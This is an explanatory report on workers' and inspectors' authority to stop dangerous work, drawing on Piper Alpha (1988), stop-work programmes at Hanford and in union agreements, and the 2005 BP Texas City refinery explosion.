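Evidence that stopping work makes companies safer is weak. In New Zealand, 95% of surveyed workplaces that identified improvements after an assessment had made them or were doing so, but this figure is self-reported, and most assessments do not end in a prohibition notice. According to the New York City Department of Buildings' *Mayor Adams and DOB Commissioner Oddo Release Annual Construction Safety Report* (2025), injuries on the city's building sites fell by 30% in 2024, while the city carried out a record number of inspections, over 416,000. In 2015, however, stop-work orders and accidents both rose. Inspectors issue more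 orders when sites are more dangerous, so comparing the number of orders with the number of accidents does not show whether the orders make sites safer.

An order can stop dangerous work without making the employer competent, and some companies keep reoffending. Two linked operators, NRW and Array, accounted for 36.2% of all violations in the Gulf in 2025, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. Array's violations fell sharply in the second half of the year, but inspections of its facilities fell even more, so violations per inspection rose. In the Pacific, inspectors cited the operator DCOR for 70 violations in 2025 and part of 2026, and 66 of them required a shut-in. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026) suggests that the age of DCOR's platforms contributed. In London, inspectors served nine notices on Nofax Enterprises for a single building site, five of them prohibition notices. They then visited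 the company's other sites and found systemic failings in management, according to HSE.

Fines do not always add much pressure. In July 2022, BSEE's inspectors found corrosion severe enough to endanger people boarding an Arena Offshore facility, a hazard similar to the one Conner thought he had found. BSEE (2026) lists a penalty of $33,912 and a payment date three years later. Losing a few days' production could easily cost an operator more than that, so a shut-in is probably the stronger incentive.

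### What inspectors miss

Inspectors are rarely on site. In 2025 they spent an average of 41 hours at each US mine, about one working week, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). The average was 224 hours at coal mines and 21 at other mines. Miners are on site all year and know which guards come off when production falls behind and which alarms people have learned to ignore.

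Managers can also tidy up if they know an inspector is coming. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, MSHA began surprise inspections of mines with poor records. Its inspectors arrived in the evening in unmarked vehicles and seized the mine's phones so that nobody on the surface could warn those underground, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*, but they still saw only what was happening on that shift.

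An inspector has some advantages over a worker. The mine's managers cannot dismiss the inspector or give the job to someone more willing, and breaking the inspector's order has legal consequences. Inspectors can also compare sites and bring specialists. But they depend on workers to tell them where to look, which is one reason Bud's Offshore Energy counts conversations with crews, including contractors, among the benefits of a visit. The Nordic system uses both kinds of knowledge by letting workers' representatives stop work and having an inspector settle disputes. Offshore, the inspector may have to come by helicopter, so the people on board have to deal with a danger that develops within minutes.

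## Piper Alpha, 1988: the neighbouring platforms that kept producing

On the night of 6 July 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea grew out of control in about 20 minutes. It killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers, more than any other offshore oil and gas accident. Piper Alpha shared pipelines with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, whose crews could see the fire. The offshore installation manager on each had the authority to shut down production, but both waited for instructions from shore. Claymore did not stop pumping oil until 55 minutes after the first explosion, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London.

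### How the platforms were connected

Piper stood about 110 miles northeast of Aberdeen, according to *Process Safety*, a review of the disaster thirty years on. Occidental Petroleum operated Piper and Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan. All three sent their oil to the Flotta terminal in Orkney. Tartan's oil went to Claymore first, and the combined stream joined Piper's export line about 20 miles west of Piper. Claymore and Tartan didn't normally send oil to Piper, but their pumps helped maintain pressure in a line that led back to it.

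Piper was also the hub for gas. One of its gas lines ran to MCP-01, a platform that compressed gas on its way to the Scottish mainland.

| Pipeline | Diameter | Contents on 6 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Piper to Flotta | 30 inches | Oil from all three platforms |
| Tartan to Piper | 18 inches | Tartan's gas, at about 127 bar |
| Piper to MCP-01 | 18 inches | Tartan's gas on its way to shore, at about 127 bar |
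| Piper to Claymore | 16 inches | Gas from Piper, at roughly 70 bar |

Piper was not exporting its own gas that week. Sylvester-Evans (1990) explains that the crew had filled the Claymore line with gas and then, on 3 July, shut down the module that treated Piper's gas for maintenance. Tartan's gas crossed Piper without entering its processing equipment.

The three gas lines held close to 2,000 tonnes of gas, while Piper's own equipment held only about 80 tonnes of oil and gas. Each pipeline had an emergency shutdown valve on the platform. Closing it could keep gas out of Piper's equipment, but could not stop gas escaping through a hole on the pipeline side of the valve in the riser, the pipe running from the seabed to the platform. Valves on the seabed would have limited such a leak. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, said in a 2018 speech that Occidental's management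 had rejected them as impractical (The Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*).

### The night of 6 July

Piper had two pumps for condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas. During the day, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from one of them and covered the opening with a metal disc, which they tightened only by hand. At 21:45 the other pump stopped. The night shift found a permit for the first pump's overhaul but not the separate permit for the valve work, and tried to start that pump. Condensate escaped around the disc and exploded at about 22:00.

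The control-room operator, Geoff Bollands, pressed the emergency stop, which shut Piper's wells and ended its production. Nobody pressed the separate buttons for the gas lines to Tartan and Claymore, though the valves on those lines probably closed anyway when the power failed. The explosion wrecked the control room and disabled the public address system. Piper's radio operator sent a mayday at 22:04 and had to abandon the radio room at 22:08.

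At 22:06 the heat burst oil pipes and vessels, and a large oil fire began. Piper's wells had stopped feeding it, but the shutdown valve on the main export line was leaking. Pressure from Claymore could push oil that had already left the platform back through the valve and into the fire.

The offshore installation managers on Claymore and Tartan learned of the explosion and fire shortly before 22:20. Both decided to keep producing until Aberdeen told them to stop. At about 22:20 the oil fire burned through the riser from Tartan, and the escaping gas became a huge jet of flame, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. After that, nobody could have saved the platform. Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the initial gas release at about 3 tonnes per second.

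Tartan shut its gas line at about 22:30, ten minutes after the line had burst. Its manager had kept the gas flowing at a superior's direction, according to The Maritime Executive's *July 6, 1988*. The crew did not start releasing the pressure in the line until about 23:20.

According to the same article, Claymore's manager had no permission from Occidental's control centre to shut down, and Claymore pumped oil until "the second explosion", for which the article gives no time. The insurers' figure of 55 minutes would mean it stopped at about 22:55, just after the line to MCP-01 burst at 22:50. The 22:50 explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its three crew and the six men they had just picked up. Claymore's manager eventually received the order from Aberdeen and began to release the pressure in the gas line to Piper, but the line burst at 23:20, before he had finished. By 00:45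 almost all of Piper had collapsed into the sea.

### Why the managers waited

The inquiry's hearings lasted 180 days, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that Occidental was unprepared for such a disaster and that Piper's own offshore installation manager was poorly trained for it and overwhelmed, according to Newswise's *Oil Platform Managers' Competence Is Key to Containing Damage During Crises*. The manager never ordered an evacuation. His inaction and the breakdown in command that followed contributed to the number of deaths.

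After 22:08 Piper had no radio room from which its crew could ask the neighbouring platforms to stop producing or tell them which valves had closed. Claymore's crew could see a fire but could not tell that their own oil might be feeding it.

Even so, a large fire on a connected platform was a strong reason to stop. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* says that the crews "did not feel empowered" to shut down without instruction from shore. On a normal day, asking shore first makes some sense, because a stop on one platform affects everyone who uses the same pipelines, and staff in a control centre can see the whole network. But it works only if the people on shore can be reached quickly and know enough to decide. That night, both managers could see the fire, while the people in Aberdeen were more than 100 miles away from it.

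The Maritime Executive attributes the reliance on orders from shore to the cost of a shutdown, since production would have taken several days to restart. It gives no source, but the explanation is plausible because managers would have had to justify days of lost production if they stopped unnecessarily, but could share the blame with head office if they waited for orders.

Occidental's other decisions that summer also favoured production. The company had planned to shut Piper down during major construction and maintenance, but chose to keep it running. On the night of the disaster, the crew could have left both condensate pumps off. Bollands said that, at worst, they would have had to stop making condensate and burn off the gas. He disputed the claim in some documentaries that leaving the pumps off would have shut down the whole platform.

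Production was also harder to halt because different companies ran the platforms. Occidental's control centre could order Claymore to stop, but Tartan's manager answered to Texaco, and nobody offshore had authority over all three platforms. The US offshore rule of 2013 addresses this gap only for facilities that are attached or work close together.

### What an earlier shutdown could have changed

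Stopping Tartan's gas sooner would have made very little difference. Tartan was sending about 33 million cubic feet a day, or roughly 15 tonnes in the half hour between the first explosion and Tartan's shutdown. The three lines already held more than a hundred times as much. Removing the danger would have meant emptying the lines, which a report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned would take hours. The first line burst after 20 minutes. The inquiry therefore thought it unlikely that faster action on the gas lines would have saved Piper.

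If the neighbouring platforms had stopped producing oil earlier, the pressure in the export line would have dropped and less oil would have flowed back through the leaking valve. The fire might then have taken longer to burn through the Tartan riser, though nobody can say how much longer. The two managers learned of the fire only shortly before the riser failed, so even an immediate shutdown would probably have come too late to protect it. To gain useful time, they would have had to hear of the fire and act within a few minutes of the first mayday.

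The Maritime Executive's stronger claim, that the fire would have burnt out without oil from the two neighbours, is hard to accept because the line to Flotta already held around 70,000 tonnes of oil and five of Piper's wells were still burning after the platform collapsed. The gas alone was enough to destroy the platform once the Tartan riser had failed.

The oil fire also produced thick black smoke, which kept people from the lifeboats and the helideck. Most of those whose bodies were recovered died from breathing smoke and gas. All the survivors escaped by jumping into the sea or climbing down to it, some after the Tartan riser failed. With less oil, there might have been less smoke and a few more people might have escaped, but this is a guess.

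The managers knew none of this when they decided to wait. They could not tell whether their production was affecting the people on Piper, and stopping would have lost them a few days' output. On the information they had, they should have stopped at once, even if that might not have changed the outcome.

### What changed in British law

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw production, to HSE. Parliament then passed the Offshore Safety Act 1992. In March 1991, Wakeham had told the Commons about a letter from a widow who feared that the press, the public and Parliament were forgetting North Sea safety (Hansard, 1991).

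The most important change was the safety case, a document in which the operator describes an installation's major hazards and shows that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. By late 1993 operators had to submit one to HSE for every platform and rig in British waters. They had to show in advance that people could survive a fire long enough to escape, with a protected refuge and emergency systems that would keep working. Many of Piper's emergency systems had failed within minutes.

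The number of accidental oil and gas releases fell under the new regime, and so did the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The fall in releases is the better evidence about process safety. But other things changed in the North Sea over the same years, and neither figure measures whether a manager would now shut down sooner because of a fire on a neighbouring platform.

Some of the reforms made the outcome depend less on a neighbouring platform manager's decision to stop production. Regulations of 1989 covered where operators must put shutdown valves on risers and when they need valves on the seabed. A well-placed valve can limit how much gas feeds a fire even if the manager hesitates.

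The law also became more demanding of managers. Regulations from 1995 require every installation to have a competent offshore installation manager, who is responsible for the safety of everyone on board and within 500 metres (Jennings, 2019, *The oil and gas industry, the Offshore Installation Manager (OIM)*). That distance covers a supply boat alongside but not another platform 20 miles away. A manager's duty to stop production for a distant platform therefore has to come from another source, such as an agreed emergency plan for the connected platforms.

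Researchers found that companies had been choosing offshore installation managers (OIMs) in ways that revealed little about how they would act in an emergency. HSE's *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management* drew on a survey of 38 companies employing OIMs. Slaven and Flin (1994), in *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, found that companies relied mainly on past performance, appraisals and managers' recommendations, and seldom on formal assessment. Someone who has run a platform well for years may never have had to stop it against the company's wishes. Companies had begun to use realistic simulations to train managers and assess how they handled emergencies, and Slaven and Flin suggested also using the results to select them. Jennings was still calling for changes to how companies assess OIMs' competence 25 years later.

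Regulations of 1989 also let offshore workers elect safety representatives, whether or not they belonged to a union, but gave workers no power to halt work. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, Cullen later recommended that the regulator, operators and contractors encourage the workforce to take part in safety, and that supervisors involve their crews in it every day. Many workers wanted more, and after the disaster they formed the Offshore Industry Liaison Committee, which organised large strikes in the summers of 1989 and 1990 and later became a trade union.

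## Company stop-work programmes from the 1990s to today

No US offshore rule required stop-work authority until 2013, but some employers wrote it into their own policies much earlier. In September 1995 the US Department of Energy, which owns several former nuclear weapons sites, issued an order covering both stopping and refusing work, *Worker Protection Management for DOE Federal and Contractor Employees*. Workers who discovered an imminent danger or other serious hazard could stop work only "through their supervisors", so they had to persuade a supervisor before they could stop somebody else. They could decline a task themselves if they reasonably believed it might kill or seriously injure them and there was no time to go through the usual channels. The department removed the words about supervisors from a later version of the order.

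At least one oil refinery had a stop-work policy by 1999. That February, workers at Tosco's Avon refinery in California were replacing pipe on a tower while the unit was still running. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, spilled onto the hot tower and ignited, killing four of the workers. Tosco's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. According to the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) disagreed. It considered good planning more effective, because workers who stop a job already under way may have to contradict a supervisor while idle contractors cost the refinery money.

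Offshore, both BP and the drilling contractor Transocean had stop-work programmes by the time of the Macondo blowout in 2010. Transocean now obliges every employee to call a "Time Out for Safety" if anything does not look, smell or feel right. After the blowout its chief executive, Steven Newman, described calling a time-out as a right and an obligation, according to Jackson Free Press. But HSE inspectors had found a culture of blame when they visited four of the company's North Sea rigs the year before the blowout. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the inspectors' leaked report praised the company's training but described workers who avoided risky jobs because they expected to be fired if they made a mistake. Workers on those rigs had good reason to doubt that they could call a time-out without being punished.

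Companies also had reasons to adopt a programme that were largely unrelated to whether workers would use it. According to SHRM, a programme could help an employer join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise exemplary employers. In 2016, API told OSHA that its members had implemented such programmes. API also maintains that all workers in the industry have stop-work authority, but the United Steelworkers point out that it offers no evidence for this.

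### How the authority changed at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium during the Cold War, and contractors have been cleaning it up since the late 1980s. In August 1993, a worker there taped a rock to a rope and dropped it into a pipe, one of two serious mishaps that month. Two days later, the managing contractor, Westinghouse Hanford, halted all nonessential work at the tank farms, where the site keeps radioactive waste in underground tanks. The halt affected at least 350 workers, according to *New safety crackdown at Hanford*.

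Managers were less successful at getting workers to take part in safety. *Safety At Fluor Hanford (A) Case Study* (Arnold, 2009) describes a 1990s programme that focused on workers' unsafe behaviour. Management imposed it, and workers saw it as a way to blame them for accidents. The site's security force had a better record with a programme that its managers developed with unionised staff.

In November 2004, the Hanford Advisory Board warned in *Stop Work Authority* (2004) that construction crews rarely, if ever, stopped work for safety. The board blamed fear of reprisal and pressure from colleagues, and asked for one policy for everybody on the site, including subcontractors. The department replied the following month in *Hanford Advisory Board (HAB) Consensus Advice #167* (2004), agreeing to write a site-wide policy with input from contractors and labour.

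Workers did later use the authority at the tank farms. In 2016 a stop-work order barred work in the waste storage areas without a supplied-air respirator. The site's union council and the tank farm contractor signed a memorandum to lift it, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Hanford Contractor, Labor Group Sign MOU on Stop Worker Order* (2016). In March 2017 a single union employee with concerns about beryllium, a toxic metal, called a stop that lasted about a day, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* (2017). These cases show that a stop could hold up important work at the site, though not how often workers stopped smaller jobs.

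### Three procedures compared

The table compares Hanford's procedure, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010), with the contractor's version that Eric Bertolet of TOPCOR described to SHRM, and with a 2021 agreement between the United Steelworkers and the Delaware City refinery.

| | Hanford | TOPCOR | Delaware City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Every employee on the site, whoever employs them | Every worker | Every employee |
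| Trigger | Belief in a danger to people, the facility or the environment; unclear instructions | Perceived unsafe condition or behaviour | Good-faith belief that work is unsafe, unhealthy or against safety rules |
| Record | Corrective actions, in a logbook or similar | A form, if the concern proves valid | Every case, in an electronic system |
| If the worker and supervisor disagree | The union's safety representative and management must agree | The worker moves to another job | The department manager and local union president assess the job |
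| Restart | After correction and an explanation to the worker | By a designated person | When safe; names nobody to decide |
| Protection | No reprisal; the worker may stay anonymous | No retribution | No retaliation or lost pay, even if the worker was wrong |
| Training | None specified | In recognising unsafe work | Before starting work, then annually |

The procedures differ most when the worker still thinks the job is unsafe after the investigation. At Hanford the stop stays in place until the union's safety representative and the company's management both agree that the issue is resolved. Bertolet would reassign the worker without penalty. That makes it easier to speak up, but the rest of the crew may resume a job that their colleague still considers dangerous, which turns the stop into a refusal by one person.

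Hanford's grounds for stopping work are also unusually broad. The federal rule behind the procedure, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires contractors to let workers stop a task if the workers reasonably believe it poses an imminent risk of serious harm and there is too little time for normal reporting. Hanford's workers can also stop to clarify their instructions or propose extra precautions. The electricity company Southern Company similarly lets employees and contractors stop work when they do not clearly understand how a risk is being controlled. These broader grounds suit process hazards better than a test of visible danger, because a worker may notice that a valve is missing from the plan without knowing what would happen if the job continued.

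Anonymity helps at Hanford too. A worker can ask a safety representative to call the stop and negotiate the solution, so the supervisor need not learn who complained. In a crew of three, the supervisor may still be able to guess.

### One site, several employers

All contractors at the Hanford site follow one stop-work procedure, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) describes as contractually binding. All the contractors approved it, and the presidents of the labour councils agreed to it. A subcontractor's electrician can therefore stop another company's crew without working out whose policy applies. Furst (2022) warns in *The 'stop work authority' approach* that where no common rule exists, workers may assume they cannot stop another subcontractor's employee.

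Hanford's documents have not always set the same standard for stopping work. The stop-work policy in one version of the department's *Plateau Remediation Contract* is for employees who are "convinced" that a danger exists, while the 2010 procedure requires only that they believe it. The stricter word could matter if a contractor later disciplined somebody for stopping without good reason, though few workers would check the contract before stopping a job.

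A contract can also give stop-work authority to the wrong people. In October 2007, painters working for the contractor RPI were recoating a water tunnel at Xcel Energy's hydroelectric plant in Colorado. An addendum to their contract let Xcel's employees stop RPI's work if they saw unsafe practices, but did not give RPI's crew the same authority. Solvent the crew was using to clean equipment caught fire inside the tunnel, which had only one way out, and five of the 11 workers died. The crew might not have stopped the job even if the addendum had let them.

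### What the Steelworkers bargained for

Gerard Borne of United Steelworkers Local 13-750 led the union's work with Shell's managers on a stop-work process for the company's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The process inspired the union's 2022 guide, which is dedicated to Borne. The United Steelworkers published a template and nine recommended steps that other local unions can use in negotiations, but did not include Norco's text in the guide.

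In this model, the worker stops the job and contacts a union steward. Managers and union representatives investigate together, and either side can bring in experts. The worker, the union and the employer must all be satisfied before the job restarts, and until then the employer may not give it to another worker. If the employer denies that there is a hazard, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator while the worker stays off the job. Everyone affected keeps full pay, even if the worker was wrong. In Sweden, by contrast, pay depends on whether the stop had good grounds.

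Management can include most of this in a policy it writes itself, but it can also change that policy. US labour law requires private employers with a union to bargain in good faith over safety if the union asks, and the union can enforce any resulting agreement as a contract. The union argues that employers are also less likely to retaliate against workers who act together. This is plausible, but the guide is meant to help unions win such agreements, and it does not compare accidents or stops under management-written and negotiated programmes.

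The agreements that the guide quotes are narrower than the template. At Delaware City, management gives the final instruction not to do the work, and the published text does not provide for arbitration. The union's agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs provides for arbitration, but only for workers who refuse unsafe work, not for those who stop everyone's work. Chevron Phillips agreed that stopped work would resume only after the affected personnel reached a consensus.

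Even the union's nine steps don't let any worker shut down a whole unit. If the danger involves an operation rather than a particular job, the worker should *recommend* to a supervisor that it stop, which is close to the Department of Energy's 1995 wording. This caution is reasonable because a badly handled shutdown can be dangerous, but it leaves workers with the least power over the hazards that could kill the most people.

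The union also opposes making stop-work authority a duty, because an employer can then blame workers for not using it, as Tosco did. It wants agreements to prohibit such blame. Hanford and Transocean describe stopping work as an obligation or responsibility. This may help a hesitant worker justify stopping, since they can say they had no choice, but it also gives managers an excuse if nobody stops a job that ends badly.

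### What a count of stops can show

A company could publish the number of times workers used its programme as evidence that it works. Such counts are hard to find, and the United Steelworkers note that there are few studies of American programmes. Counts would also be hard to compare, because two sites with the same number of stops could report very different totals depending on what each records. Bertolet requires a form only when the worker's concern proves valid, so an unnecessary stop may go unrecorded. The union wants a form for every stop, including those resolved quickly, and its template also requires a record when somebody only threatens to stop a job.

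Even a complete list of work stoppages would leave out failed attempts to stop work. In one incident at Hanford's tank farms, 12 workers inhaled radioactive gas even though a technician tried to intervene, according to ISHN's *Cleanup schedule compromises safety at nuke site, critics charge*.

Some figures that look like counts of stops are counts of observation cards, which workers on many drilling rigs use to report safe or unsafe behaviour. *Safety On A Drilling Rig* (Henson, 2013) explains that one such programme is called STOP. A worker can fill in a card without stopping any work.

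A low count of stoppages may mean that a site is safe or that workers are afraid to stop work. The Hanford Advisory Board suspected fear, which was a more convincing explanation than that construction crews at a contaminated nuclear site almost never met a hazard worth stopping for. Bertolet thinks that frequent stops point to bigger safety problems, since the employer should have dealt with the hazards earlier. But the count may also rise because workers have begun to trust the programme, or because supervisors have started to record every reminder to wear gloves as a stoppage.

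To tell these apart, a company would need to report the hours worked, how many concerns proved valid, how long each stop lasted and whether contractors' staff called any of them. It would also need to count stops for personal and process hazards separately. In a simple total, the beryllium stop at Hanford counts the same as a two-minute pause to fetch a harness. If almost all the stops concern harnesses and gloves, managers can learn very little from the total about the risk of an explosion. Lyndol Dew, a senior executive at the drilling contractor Diamond Offshore, had a similar worry about injury figures after reading a report on a 2005 accident in Texas. According to Hart Energy, Dew asked colleagues whether their concern with slips, trips and falls was making them miss "the big picture".

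### Awards and quotas

Prizes can make the figures less reliable. Anthony Gonzales won $1,000 after refusing to weld beside a gas leak, which probably encouraged others to speak up. But if a company pays for every stop, or requires a certain number of cards each week, workers have a reason to report trivial or invented hazards. The easiest cards to write usually concern personal safety, since anyone can spot missing goggles.

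Fear can also lead workers to enter false safety data. In *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, Urbina (2010) reported on a Transocean-commissioned survey of workers on the Deepwater Horizon. According to a summary of the article by the law firm Parker Waichman LLP, many of them had entered fake data in START, the company's system for tracking safety issues, because they feared reprisals.

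Awards for good results can discourage bad news as well. *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that Transocean gave its top managers safety bonuses for the year of the disaster, and that federal regulators had given both BP and Transocean safety prizes over the years. The United Steelworkers warn that rewards for zero injuries may stop workers from reporting injuries. The union supports recognising people who stop work, if they agree to the publicity. CCPS advises leaders to compliment workers who stop a job and not to second-guess them. A company that follows this advice should also praise workers whose stops prove unnecessary, since they had to decide before anyone knew whether the stop was needed.

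## Texas City, 2005: a refinery startup that nobody halted

On 23 March 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed during a startup. The fuel vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rate, a third of the industry average, had reassured BP's managers. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which draws on 370 interviews and the control system's records. Several people could have stopped the startup that day or in the weeks before. At a meeting that morning, managers decided that the startup should not go ahead, but nobody told the crew.

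### The tower

The 170-foot tower was part of a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. It separated a liquid called raffinate into a light part, which left the top as vapour, and a heavy part, which left the bottom as liquid. During startup, operators were supposed to keep about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. The level transmitter, which measured the liquid's height, covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower.

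If the pressure rose too high, relief valves released the tower's contents into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The stack had no flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. BP, and Amoco before their merger, had passed up several chances to connect one. In 2002 the refinery manager saved $150,000 by choosing not to make a neighbouring unit's new flare line big enough to serve this unit too. BP had also placed trailers for contractors working on other units as close as 121 feet to the drum.

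### Known faults and a skipped review

BP had shut down this part of the unit on 21 February for maintenance. Operators reported that the level transmitter was inaccurate and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, needed repair. Supervisors decided there was too little time to fix the transmitter before the startup and planned to do it afterwards. A valve for venting pressure also failed to respond in February and again on 22 March. A frontline supervisor heard about it, did not order a repair and signed a form stating that all the control valves worked.

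On 22 March, technicians began checking the alarms. The supervisor the CSB calls Supervisor A told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time. The paperwork recorded the checks as complete. The operators and technicians knew about the faults, and their supervisors could have delayed the startup but did not.

The startup should also have required approval from higher-ranking managers. For two years the refinery had required a pre-startup safety review after every maintenance shutdown. A technical team led by the operations superintendent had to verify that the alarms and instruments worked, that the crew had gone through the procedure and that everyone without a role in the startup had left the area. The operations manager and the process safety manager then had to authorise the startup.

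Nobody carried out the review. The process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know it applied, perhaps partly because the written policy was still marked "For Comment". A proper review would have brought the broken instruments to the attention of managers who could postpone the startup. It would also have cleared people out of the trailers. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near the trailers, and none were involved in the startup, so the review could have saved them even if the tower had still overflowed.

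### The decision that never reached the crew

The night shift's lead operator began filling the tower at 02:15. A high-level alarm sounded at 03:09. A separate alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The operator continued until the transmitter read 99%, when the liquid was about 13 feet deep. He then stopped so that the day shift could resume, and went home about an hour early without recording which steps he had completed.

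The startup had therefore already stopped once, and somebody had to decide whether to restart it. At the shift directors' meeting early that morning, managers told a day supervisor, Supervisor B, that the startup could not proceed because the storage tanks for the tower's product were believed to be full. The shift director later said the meeting ended with the understanding that the unit would stay down. Supervisor B had no experience with the unit and was mainly occupied with another one, and the operators were not told of the decision.

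Supervisor A arrived at 07:15, more than an hour late, spoke to nobody from the night shift and told the crew to start. No manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorising the startup. The people at the meeting had the authority to stop it and believed they had done so, but their decision never reached the crew. A lock or label on the tower's feed valve, of the kind SLAC uses, might still have warned them.

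A version of the concern about storage did reach the control room, but it made matters worse. The board operator, who ran the unit from a screen, believed he must not send heavy raffinate to storage, while the lead operator thought he had told the board operator to hold back the light raffinate. When the startup resumed at 09:51, the board operator kept the valve at the bottom of the tower closed, so liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out.

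### The rising level

At 10:47 Supervisor A left for a family emergency. BP's guidelines called for experienced staff to assist with every startup, but nobody replaced him. Two technicians who knew the unit well were working elsewhere. The crew knew he had gone and could have paused the startup until somebody qualified arrived. Managers above him could have insisted on a pause, but no rule automatically stopped the startup when the required supervision ended.

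The board operator now had only the transmitter to go by.

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once liquid covered the weight, the reading depended on the liquid's density, so it fell as the furnace warmed the tower. The board operator expected the level to drop during heating and took the falling reading as a good sign, which seemed to be confirmed when the second alarm did not sound.

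He knew that the outlet valve was shut and that about 20,000 barrels a day were coming in, enough to raise the level in the tower by almost 40 feet an hour. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens, one flow meter wrongly indicated that some liquid was leaving, and BP had not trained operators to calculate the change in level from the flows.

At 12:41 the pressure jumped. The crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, and opened a vent. The board operator was also concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and over the next 15 minutes he gradually opened the outlet. This was the right correction but came too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents heated faster and expanded. When Supervisor A phoned shortly after 13:00, he too suggested relieving the pressure,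 and nobody mentioned that the tower might be too full.

The liquid spilled over the top at about 13:14 and forced open the relief valves. About four minutes later it shot out of the stack. The people in the trailers then had less than two minutes before the explosion. The operators cut the fuel to the furnace five seconds before the blast, but they never stopped the feed and had no time to sound the evacuation alarm.

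### The evidence of pressure

In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, although its maintenance spending had already fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. That spending rose by a third in 2003–2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In late 2004 BP asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's leader won back less than half of it, in a year when the site made more than $1 billion in profit.

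The refinery was also understaffed. The board operator was running three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when none was starting up. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator during startups, and an experienced supervisor had raised the problem again five months before the explosion. The training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed, in part by making the crew focus on the pressure rather than its cause.

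The crew's departures from the written procedure were typical. Computer records covered 19 startups over five years, including this one. Operators filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of them, and level and pressure both stayed within limits in only one. They kept the level high because a low level could shut down or damage the furnace and delay the startup. Nobody had taught them that a high level was dangerous, and each startup that ended without a fire made the habit look safer. Managers could have seen this pattern in the records but did not review them.

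In late 2004 BP also had a consultancy, Telos, survey 1,080 employees about safety and interview 112. Telos reported that production pressure, lack of time and understaffing were the main causes of accidents at the site, and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees felt that investigators were too quick to blame operators. Some said they had pointed out dangerous conditions and been told that "the unit cannot come down now". According to the refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

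These findings are strong evidence about reporting and about the answer workers expected if they asked to stop a unit, but they do not show how many people would have stopped one they believed to be dangerous. After a fire in March 2004, BP's investigators had similarly described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Workers had discovered a thinning pipe near the end of a maintenance shutdown, but the refinery started the unit without repairing it.

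The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. BP set it up at the CSB's urging, and its members included a union safety specialist and several engineers. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion. As Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal, it concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that "people can forget to be afraid" when years pass without a process accident.

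### Pressure or ignorance?

The CSB held that cost-cutting and production pressure had impaired safety at the refinery. But for the last few hours, the operators' ignorance of the danger is clearly a better explanation of why they did not stop. The CSB described nobody in the control room who wanted to stop the startup but was afraid to. Crews at the refinery had shut units down when they recognised an emergency, including in 1994, when another tower in the same unit overfilled. On 23 March the operators thought the level was normal and falling, so they had no reason to use a right to stop work, however well protected.

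Pressure matters more for the earlier decisions. Supervisors said they did not have time to repair the transmitter or check the alarms. Cuts had reduced the training that might have taught operators about overfilling and the number of staff who might have noticed it. Much of the crew's ignorance therefore resulted from decisions about time and money made by people who had been warned.

Cost-cutting did not cause all of the failures. The hazard studies of 1993, 1998 and 2003 all failed to identify the danger of an overflow, and the coordinator missed the pre-startup review because of unfamiliarity with the requirement, not haste. It is also hard to say how much difference a larger budget would have made, because refineries that made similar cuts and did not explode are not investigated in the same detail.

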